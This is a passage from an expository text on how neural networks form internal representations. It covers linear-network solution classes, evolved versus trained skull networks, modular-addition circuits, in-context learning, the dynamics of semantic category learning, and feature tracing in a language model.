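*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how much freedom of this kind a two-layer linear network has, for any training data. It describes four classes of weights that all reach the lowest possible training error. In the table, X is the training inputs and ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M.

| Class of solution | What it minimises besides the training error | Hidden representation |
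|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall map | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed, apart from rotations and reflections |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed, apart from rotations and reflections |

The product h·h′ of two items' hidden representations measures how similar the items are in the hidden layer. For both minimum-norm classes, the training data determine all of these similarities, and Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific. For general and least-squares solutions, the representations are task-agnostic, because the similarities depend on which weights the network has.

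Their example is a network that must place 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories. Each item's input is a list of random numbers. The correct output is a list of 31 zeros and ones, which record whether the item is alive, a plant, a vegetable and so on. The network has 16 hidden units, so the hidden representations of all the items form a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, which one can print as a picture.

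Braun and colleagues found a least-squares solution in which this picture is an elephant. They chose input weights that turn the items into the columns of the elephant, fitted output weights that decode those columns, and finished with gradient descent. The network still solves the task, but the similarities in its hidden layer do not reflect the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, the picture looks unstructured, yet items that are close in the hierarchy have similar hidden representations. (How training can bring a linear network to such a representation is a question for the next section.)

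### Which kinds of noise rule out the elephant

A network can generalise well and tolerate noise in its inputs while keeping the elephant in its hidden layer. Its error on new data depends only on the product W₂W₁, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. Input noise passes through the same product and favours least-squares solutions, which include the network with the elephant.

Noise in the weights disturbs each layer separately. If the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the expected loss over P training examples is, up to a constant,

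(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²) / 2P

and only minimum representation-norm solutions make this as small as possible. Among the networks that fit the training data, then, the ones that best withstand noise in their weights all have task-specific representations.

The eight-weight network shows the same effect. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight typically shifts the plain network's outputs for items A, B and C by about 0.02 and the stretched network's by about 0.16. The stretched network's output weight of 10 magnifies errors from the hidden layer, and its hidden activations of 10 magnify errors in the output weights. Noise in the inputs affects the two networks equally.

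The theorem applies only at the exact minimum, so a fairly robust network can still keep some arbitrary structure. Ordinary training also does not perturb the weights in this way. Braun and colleagues suggest that penalties on large weights may have a similar effect, which would help explain why separately trained networks often develop similar representations.

They also ran simulations with ReLU networks, for which nobody has a complete description of the solutions. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise the MNIST digits, starting from small weights. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted label of every training image stayed the same. This is a weaker condition than keeping the outputs the same, since the ten output values could change as long as the same one stayed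 highest.

In a stricter test, they used four changes that preserve the outputs exactly, at least on the training data:

- They multiplied a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divided its outgoing weights by the same number.
- They added units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.
- They duplicated units and halved the outgoing weights.
- They changed input weights in directions that never occur in the training images. (For example, a pixel that is black in every training image can have any weight.)

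None of these changes raised the error on new images when there was almost no noise. Input noise harmed only the networks whose weights had been altered in unused input directions. Weight noise harmed the rescaled networks and those with extra units, although the effect was smaller when the units were duplicates, because their errors partly average out. These results agree with the linear theory, but they cover only one small architecture and one easy dataset.

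### Two networks that draw the same skull

Researchers put the elephants there, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks whose weights nobody chose by hand.

One of them came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT mutated their networks to produce the next generation. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it with gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two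 pictures look identical.

Because the inputs are positions in a picture, one can also draw each hidden unit's activation as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patches, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make the skull wink. Changing one in the trained network produces meaningless distortions.

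Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it encodes one regularity several times in disconnected pieces (for instance, once for each side of the skull), and entangled, because features that should vary independently affect one another. The opposite is a "unified factored representation", which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. Both networks are equally good proof that a network can represent the function.

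The comparison does not isolate the cause of the difference. The evolved network grew gradually from a simple one as people selected the pictures they liked, which tended to be symmetrical and adaptable. The trained network had a fixed architecture and a single target from the start. Kumar and colleagues mention earlier experiments that ran NEAT with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and produced bloated networks. The fixed target may therefore matter more than gradient descent.

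They also consider whether the trained network only looks disorganised because they examined individual units, when its meaningful features might lie along combinations of units. They think this is unlikely because principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, did not reveal an orderly representation. Moving the weights in random directions also still broke up the trained network's skull image, while the evolved network's skull varied in meaningful ways.

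The evidence that language models have the same problem is much weaker. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got a sum of chickens, ducks and geese wrong all three times. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence of separate procedures for the same sum. But a single adding procedure would also fail if the model passed it the wrong numbers whenever the sentence was about animals. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that its correct answers don't show whether it used one procedure or several.

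### Whether the disorder is inevitable and whether it matters

Later work suggests that gradient descent can also produce networks unlike the trained skull. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept Picbreeder's sparse wiring, drew new random values for the remaining weights and trained them. Many hidden units came out symmetrical. In another experiment, they repeatedly removed units from a dense network that closely resembled others in the same layer. This cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and produced clearer features, which three standard pruning methods did not do with the same number of weights. The number of layers also mattered, and the best number differed from picture to picture.

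The score is the share of nonzero weights that one can perturb while a vision-language model still recognises the object. A weight with almost no influence on the picture would also count, so I would trust the pictures of the hidden units more than the score.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the pictures instead of people. One of the evolved networks drew a skull. When its weights were perturbed, the image changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, but none of the weights had a clear role such as opening the mouth. People's choices may explain why the original Picbreeder skull had such weights, but it was also a different skull.

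Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead. A second network learns to compress and reconstruct the main network's hidden representations, and the main network is trained to keep them compressible while it learns its task. With this addition, gradient descent produced a nearly identical image of Picbreeder's butterfly with much more regular hidden units. The method also helped a transformer learn division modulo 97, a task where networks often fit the training examples long before they can solve new ones. The transformer reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the training steps it needed without the method (comparing median runs out of eight).

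If two networks have the same outputs, it might seem not to matter which one we have. It does matter once training continues. Consider two networks that compute |x|:

k [ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)] with k = 1

p ReLU(x) + q x with p = 2 and q = −1

Suppose we now train both networks to output 2x, using only positive inputs and adjusting only k in the unified network and p and q in the entangled one. In the unified network, k becomes 2, so the output at x = −1 also becomes 2 and the function stays symmetric. In the entangled network, p and q receive the same gradient and each rise by ½, which lowers the output at x = −1 to ½. The two networks computed the same function before this training and were trained on the same examples, but their outputs at x = −1 now differ by a factor of four.

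Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether networks with unified representations forget less, using hand-built networks for |x| and networks that generate Picbreeder images. They repeatedly trained each network on part of its inputs, first towards a variation of the original pattern and then back to the original, and measured the error on the remaining inputs. Networks with unified representations forgot substantially less. Training new networks to copy these representations also reduced forgetting, which suggests that the representation itself matters, not just the way it arose. The advantage depends on the new pattern, because a change that is too large or incompatible with the network's regularities destroys those regularities. The tasks are very small, and Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote the original skull paper.

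### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 12, it works like hours on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Small networks can learn modular addition perfectly, and researchers have studied in detail how they compute it.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered small transformers trained on modular addition. They concluded that the networks convert addition into rotation around a circle, and checked this by examining the weights and activations and by removing particular frequencies.

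Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock algorithm:

1. The network represents a number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number.
2. It multiplies coordinates to add the angles, using cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and the corresponding formula for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a+b−c), which is highest for the correct sum.

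They described another method, the pizza algorithm, that starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre that depends only on the sum. Absolute values, which ReLU units can compute easily, turn this into the score

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c)

On a clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two positions, which lies in the direction of 210 degrees. For 1 + 1, which also equals 2, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees, so the network has to treat opposite directions alike.

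For 1 + 7, the two points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint is also the centre for 2 + 8, which has a different answer, so a single pizza cannot get both right. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of k.

With p = 59, Zhong and colleagues found that a transformer with constant attention behaved as the pizza algorithm predicts, and one with standard attention as the clock algorithm predicts. When they kept only three circles, the standard network still answered everything correctly, while the constant-attention network's accuracy was 91.4%, falling to 32.8% with only one circle. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's output scores on isolated circles, and the clock formula about 75%. The two kinds of network give the same answers but different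 output scores, so strictly they compute different functions that solve the same task.

A capacity proof for this task could simply use a table of all 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums, without any circles or angles.

More recent work disputes that there are two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined groups of units that share a frequency, including those in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In both networks, the inputs to these units formed the same flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds of network, despite their lower-level differences, as approximate versions of the Chinese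 Remainder Theorem, a classical method that combines several remainders into an answer.

The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain. The dispute is about whether they amount to different algorithms or variants of one, which depends partly on how much detail an algorithm includes. Even Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report some variety. When a network without attention received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, its units formed a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes four dimensions to describe here instead of two.

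The choice of description can also make an orderly mechanism look messy. Earlier work had found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use a dense mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing multiplication with waves suited to addition. In terms of discrete logarithms, the representation is sparse and the network multiplies by adding, a mechanism as orderly as the one for addition. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7 run through 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. The numbers 2 and 4 are the second and fourth powers, so their product is the sixth power, 1, which is the remainder when 8 is divided by 7.

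### Attention as a step of gradient descent

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives a construction for how a transformer could do this.

Suppose that the prompt contains N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new input x, and the task is to predict the new output with a linear rule v·x. Start at v = 0 and take one step of gradient descent with learning rate η on half the average squared error. The result is v = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction is

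(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

An attention head without the softmax computes exactly this if the new input is the query, each xᵢ is a key and each yᵢ is a value. With the examples (1,0) → 2 and (0,1) → −1 and a learning rate of 2, the prediction for (1,1) is 2 − 1 = 1, and the linear rule that fits both examples also gives 1.

Von Oswald and colleagues compared their construction with trained networks, which many papers that present constructions don't do. They trained small attention-only transformers on regression tasks and found that either the learned weights matched the construction or the predictions were very similar. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent by also correcting for the curvature of the loss. For these networks, the construction describes something that training produces.

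The same formula is also a sum of the known labels, weighted by how similar each example is to the new input. It can therefore be called either a step of gradient descent or a kernel method, and no experiment on a single layer could decide between the two because they are the same calculation.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, asked whether the idea carries over to language models trained on ordinary text. They pointed out that the earlier experiments had trained transformers specifically for in-context learning, and that the hand-made weights have properties that the weights of real language models lack. In-context learning in real models also depends on the order of the examples, while a gradient step on the whole set does not. When they compared prompting LLaMA-7B with running gradient descent on the same examples,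 they found that the two changed the model's outputs in different ways. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent was still an open hypothesis.

These tests do not rule out every form of gradient descent inside a model. For instance, a language model might run something like gradient descent on a small linear model stored in its activations, but showing this would require evidence from inside the language model.

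### Do trained networks converge anyway?

Training may avoid the arbitrary internal representations that the theorems allow. Simon and colleagues include the similarity of representations across different models among the universal phenomena that a theory of deep learning should explain. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision and language models get larger, they represent the distances between items in increasingly similar ways. If that is right, the range of representations the theorems allow matters less in practice, but we would still need to explain why training doesn't produce the full range.

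The amount of convergence depends on the measure. In the earlier example of the plain and stretched networks, a linear formula predicts either hidden representation perfectly from the other, so a measure based on linear prediction rates them as identical. Comparing the distances between items A, B and C gives a correlation of only about 0.5. Yet in both networks, C is the nearest neighbour of both A and B.

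Braun and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared linear networks. How well one network's hidden layer predicted another's depended mainly on which classes of solution the networks belonged to, and less on whether they computed the same function. Even the two task-specific classes have different similarity patterns for the same function.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) reported that common similarity scores tend to rise with a network's width and depth, even when the representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence shown by global measures disappeared. The representations still shared close neighbours, including between vision and language models, but the distances to those neighbours did not match. This supports a more modest kind of convergence, in which large models seem to group the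 same pictures or sentences together without arranging everything in the same overall geometry.

If two networks place the same inputs near each other, that is weak evidence that they compute in the same way. The networks that Zhong and colleagues called clocks and pizzas both place the numbers on circles, but one loses accuracy when only three circles are left and the other does not. Comparing the circles alone could not have revealed this difference.

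## How categories form in a deep linear network

Researchers put the elephant in the hidden layer of the linear network described earlier. When gradient descent trains the same kind of network from small random weights, the hidden layer instead comes to group items by category, and theorists can calculate how this happens. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) used this calculation to model how children learn about animals and plants.

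Networks like this, with hidden layers but no activation functions, are deep linear networks. With one hidden layer, the output is again ŷ = W₂W₁x. A shallow linear network computes ŷ = Wx with a single matrix W. Setting W = W₂W₁ gives the same function, so the deep network can't represent any function that the shallow one can't. If the deep network learns differently, the reason must lie in training.

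### Four items and their properties

The smallest dataset in the paper has four items. The network receives an item and has to predict its properties.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

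Each item has its own input unit, which is on for that item and off for the others, so nothing in the input indicates that a canary is more like a salmon than like an oak.

The input-output correlation matrix Σ records how strongly each property goes with each input, averaged over the examples. Here it is just the table above times a constant. The constant speeds up or slows down all learning equally, so we can set it to 1. The singular value decomposition then splits Σ into a sum of simple patterns, or modes:

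Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each mode, v gives every item a position on a scale, u specifies which properties go with that scale, and the singular value s measures how much of the table the mode accounts for. This dataset has four modes.

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.65 |
| Animal or plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.73 |
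| Canary or salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak or rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

For the animal-plant mode, u is 0.58 for moving and −0.58 for having roots. Flying and swimming get 0.29, bark and petals get −0.29, and growing gets 0. The category "animal" is in the table because some properties occur together, and nobody gave it to the network as a label.

### How one mode grows

Suppose that the inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and vary equally, and that the learning rate is small. Averaged over the examples, gradient descent then changes the weights as follows:

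τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Here t counts passes through the data, and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate times the number of examples.

Suppose also that the starting weights line up with the modes. Each mode then develops independently of the others. If the first layer transmits a mode with strength c and the second with strength d, the equations become

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd) and τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

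Each layer learns at a speed proportional to the other layer's strength, so when both are weak, both learn slowly. The mode's overall strength is a = cd. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (c² + d²)(s − a), and if the two layers start out equally strong, this is

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at a₀ and levels off at s:

a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)]

A mode reaches half its final height at t = (τ/2s) ln[(s − a₀)/a₀]. Starting from a₀ = 0.001, a mode with s = 3 reaches that point at about 1.33τ, and one with s = 1 at about 3.45τ.

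The shallow network has only one layer, so no other layer's weights multiply the error, and its modes obey τ db/dt = s − b. Every mode is half learned at about 0.69τ, whatever its singular value. In this example the shallow network learns both modes faster than the deep network does, but it learns them at the same time.

In the deep network, the four items' shared mode reaches half its final height at 1.49τ, the animal-plant mode at 2.15τ and the two finest modes at 3.45τ. Broad distinctions come first because more of the table depends on them. Smaller starting weights make the stages sharper because they lengthen the wait before a mode rises but not the rise itself. With s = 1, a mode takes about 2.2τ to go from 10% to 90% of its final height from any small start, but reducing a₀ from a thousandth to a millionth moves the halfway point from 3.45τ to 6.9τ.

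Random weights are never perfectly aligned or equal between layers, but small ones are close enough for the formula to hold approximately. In a simulation with 16 hidden units, Saxe and colleagues found that the measured curves followed the formula.

### What the hidden layer learns, and when

An item's position in the hidden layer along each mode is √a times its entry in v. All four items start in nearly the same place. The animals then move away from the plants, and the canary and the salmon separate from each other only later. At 2.6τ the canary is about 2.3 times as far from the oak as from the salmon. By the end of training the ratio is only about 1.2, because the network has learned the finer distinctions too.

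Networks that compute the same function can have different hidden representations, but small starting weights also remove most of this freedom. Saxe and colleagues found that two networks with different small random starting weights ended up with nearly identical similarities between their hidden representations of items, even though their individual units responded differently. The similarities did not match this closely when the random starting weights were large.

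The calculation also predicts temporary mistakes. For example, the correct output for whether salmon fly is 0. Once fully learned, the shared mode contributes 0.25 to this output because one item in four flies, the animal-plant mode adds another 0.25 because one of the two animals flies, and the canary-salmon mode subtracts 0.5. Because the network learns the canary-salmon mode late, the output rises to about 0.38 at 2.6τ before it falls back to 0. The total error over all items and properties never rises, because other errors shrink by more than the salmon error grows. In the shallow network, the three contributions grow in proportion, so they cancel throughout training.

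Saxe and colleagues connect this to false beliefs that children cannot have picked up from experience, such as that worms have bones.

They model inferences about new facts too. If one teaches the network that a canary has some new property, by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output unit, other items inherit the property according to how close they are to the canary in the hidden layer. For the four items, this works out as follows:

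| When the network learns the new fact | Output for salmon | Output for oak |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8τ | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 2.6τ | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| End of training | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Early in training, the network extends the fact to almost everything, but later mainly to the other animal. Children's inferences also tend to narrow with age.

### Hierarchies in general

The result for four items might not generalise, so Saxe and colleagues analysed a family of hierarchical datasets. Each property starts at the root of a tree as +1 or −1 and passes down the branches, with a small chance of flipping sign on each branch. The items at the tips therefore share more properties if they have a more recent common ancestor. Saxe and colleagues proved that, when there are many such properties, every mode corresponds to a distinction at one level of the tree, and modes for levels nearer the root have larger singular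 values. If every branch splits into the same number of smaller ones, the time needed to learn the distinctions at a level grows exponentially with its depth.

Some categories are too faint to learn at all. Suppose that K_o objects share K_f features, each of which occurs with probability p within the category and q elsewhere, in a world of N_o objects and N_f features. The paper defines the category's coherence as

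C = (p − q)²/[q(1 − q)] × K_oK_f/√(N_oN_f)

and finds that no mode picks out the category unless C is above 1. With 1,000 objects, 1,600 features, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, a category of 40 objects and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26. One of 30 objects and 30 features has 0.71, so the network misses it. The network has the capacity to represent either category.

Saxe and colleagues call the broad-to-fine order "an inevitable consequence of deep learning dynamics" when the data are hierarchical. That is too strong, even by their own analysis, because the order depends on the singular values, and in some hierarchies the fine distinctions have larger singular values than the broad one. Suppose the two animals have mostly opposite properties, with a similarity of −0.5, as do the two plants, and each animal has a similarity of 0 to each plant. The fine distinctions then have a singular value about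 1.7 times that of the broad one, so the network learns them first.

Psychologists need this exception because people often learn and use names at a middle level ("bird") before broader or narrower ones ("animal", "robin"). Saxe and colleagues suggest that similarities of this kind could explain this order, and add that naming studies usually involve older children than the studies in which broad categories come first. Both explanations are plausible, but the theory can produce either order, so it makes a definite prediction only after someone has measured the similarities in what children experience.

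### The comparison with nonlinear networks and children

Simulations of nonlinear networks had shown the same progression long before this theory. In one by Rogers and McClelland, the hidden representations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. Saxe and colleagues put a two-dimensional picture of that network's development next to one they calculated for a linear network, and the two branch similarly. The comparison is by eye, and the linear network learned data from the family-tree model instead of the original training set. Still, the similarity suggests that the nonlinear network's activation functions were not needed to produce the branching.

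The evidence from children is also qualitative. Children generally draw broad distinctions before fine ones, and long periods of little change can end in abrupt reorganisation. The theory reproduces both patterns with very few assumptions, but it does not predict when a particular child will learn to tell a canary from a salmon.

The theory does explain a trained network's hidden representation in terms of the data, the starting weights and the learning rule. This explanation holds only under the assumptions of the derivation, and recent work has relaxed several of them.

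### Other starting weights

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) gave a firmer basis to the assumption that small random weights line up with the modes. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, they proved that if the weights start at random with a small size ε, then by the time the strongest mode has reached ordinary size, everything else in the weights is only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) in size. With ε = 0.001, this is 0.01 for singular values of 3 and 1, and about 0.09 for the two strongest modes in the four-item example. The stages therefore blur when singular values are close together.

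The assumption that both layers start equally strong matters more. The equations for c and d keep d² − c² constant throughout training. If we call this constant λ, the growth equation becomes

τ da/dt = √(λ² + 4a²) × (s − a)

With λ = 0, this is the equation from before. With λ = 10, the square root stays close to 10 for modes of the sizes used here, so modes with s = 3 and s = 1 both reach half their height at about 0.07τ. A network with the same depth and the same data can therefore learn every distinction at once, as the shallow one does. Depth makes learning in stages possible, but the starting weights determine whether it happens. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) derives exact learning dynamics for networks whose starting weights have this kind of imbalance.

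### Correlated inputs

Real inputs are not whitened. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for example, usually have similar brightness. If the main directions of variation in the input happen to match the modes, the theory needs only a small change. Where the input varies by an amount δ along a mode, the growth equation is

τ da/dt = 2a(s − δa)

*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* points out that, for a given s, input correlations change the strength at which a mode levels off, which is now s/δ, but not the rate at which it grows. Correlated inputs can still speed up or slow down learning, as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) report in the journal version of the semantic theory, because s itself depends on the inputs. If a property depends on an input direction in a fixed way, doubling the variance in that direction doubles s, and the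 network learns the mode about twice as fast.

When the input directions do not match the modes, the modes interact. According to *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026), exact formulas are then generally unavailable, even for linear networks.

### A different learning rule

The order of learning also depends on the optimiser. Muon, which has been used to train large models such as DeepSeek-V4, makes all the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix update roughly equal. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version that makes them exactly equal. All modes then grow at the same speed, and the time to complete one is proportional to √s. When a mode with s = 1 is complete, one with s = 3 is only a third complete, so the network learns the fine distinctions before the broad ones. In the four-item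 example, the network's output for whether a salmon can fly would at one stage be about −0.26, an error in the opposite direction from the one gradient descent makes.

They also tested whether the order of learning affects what a network finally learns. Their linear network had seven input sources and seven outputs connected by a shared hidden layer. Each source encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the correct answer for a number was the same everywhere. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. With ordinary gradient descent, the network learned a shared representation of the four numbers and gave correct answers for the other 35 combinations. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the training data just as well but memorised the combinations separately and did badly on the rest.

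Learning the strongest pattern first can also hurt performance. In another experiment, a convolutional network learned to classify handwritten digits from images with one extra pixel whose position indicated the correct answer. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied more on the digit's shape than Muon did, and performed better on images without the pixel. Muon performed better on those images when the pixel was bright, which made it the stronger pattern.

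### Beyond linear networks

Saxe and colleagues said that their model barely scratched the surface of semantic cognition, and that context, causal reasoning and the effects of dementia were among the things that would need a nonlinear network. The effects of dementia may not need one. People with semantic dementia tend to lose fine distinctions before broad ones, and *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia* (2025) reproduced this in a network with a linear hidden layer, provided that the network kept learning while that layer deteriorated. A likely reason is that a linear network with only three working hidden units can hold only three modes, and further training keeps the strongest.

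Zhang and colleagues offer a more general account of why nonlinear networks learn in stages. They show that the best solution for a small network reappears in larger networks, usually as a saddle, which is a point where the gradient is zero although the loss could still fall in some directions. Training from small weights can therefore stay near the best one-unit solution for a while, then move quickly to the best two-unit solution, and so on. They saw this in simulations of ReLU, convolutional and simplified attention networks, but they analyse the learning path in detail only for simpler cases, and partly with heuristic arguments.

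They measure simplicity by the number of units in use. In a linear network trained on hierarchical data, the simplest functions usually correspond to broad categories. In a ReLU network, the first stage is whichever function with few bends fits best, and it need not correspond to a category. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves a related result about how deep ReLU networks move away from a small initialization. In the best direction of escape, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. At layer 16 that is a factor of two, a much weaker guarantee than the nearly complete separation of modes in the linear case. Simon and colleagues conclude that each solvable nonlinear model captures only part of the behaviour and that no unified framework exists yet.

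Experiments on language suggest that some nonlinear networks also learn broad categories before fine ones. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* had earlier shown that networks trained on over five million words of speech to children learn meaningful groups of words, so tidy artificial data are not essential. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that models trained to predict the next word learn broad categories, which have larger singular values, faster than fine ones. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained a transformer on an artificial grammar with three levels of word categories and saved it every 1,000 steps. The broadest categories appeared very early, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the finest by step 134,000. Because the grammar was designed as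 a clean hierarchy, the experiment tests whether the order holds in a transformer more than it tests the theory's assumptions about data.

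## How deep layers of nonlinear networks come to represent meaning

In the last section's linear network, the canary and the salmon each had its own input unit. A photograph consists only of pixels, and no weighted sum of pixels separates canaries from salmon in every pose and light. Networks with activation functions can learn the distinction, and some of their deeper units respond to whole objects. Theorists have begun to derive such features from properties of the training data.

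### Object detectors without object labels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) matched hidden units to concepts automatically by comparing the regions of each image where a unit was most active with the regions that people had labelled as, say, a lamp or a wheel. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the area where the two sets of regions overlap is more than 4% of the total area they cover. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more detectors for objects and their parts appeared in the fifth.

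In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied the method to a VGG-16 network they had trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. No earlier layer matched as many kinds of object, but the number of parts peaked two layers earlier. One unit responded to airplanes, although the training labels included only scenes such as "airfield" and "runway". On a separate collection of images, this unit's activation alone distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

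They also removed units to see whether the network used them. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without these four, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, and without the top 20 it fell to 53.5%, close to guessing. Accuracy over all 365 scenes barely changed (from 53.3% to 52.6%). This helps resolve an older dispute about whether highly selective units might even harm a network, as some researchers had suggested. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argued that such units are crucial for recognising particular classes, and that averaging accuracy over hundreds of classes easily hides this.

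In the 2017 paper, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer. If the next layer reverses the rotation, the network's output stays exactly the same, as in the eight-weight network earlier. But the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, a result no capacity theorem could have predicted. Training had lined up many features with individual units. A likely reason is that ReLU acts on each unit separately, so a unit is not interchangeable with an arbitrary combination of units.

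### From Dallas to Austin

A list of detectors does not show how a network combines them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced part of a computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital, or it could have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

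Single units in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so the method starts by replacing them.

1. The researchers trained a replacement model with 30 million features, which approximately reproduces what the units do. Only a few of these features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing.
2. For this one prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the answer. They discarded the weak influences and grouped related features by hand. The result is an attribution graph.
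3. They returned to the original model, suppressed or activated whole groups of features, and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, it output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the route through the state affects the answer, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce "Sacramento".

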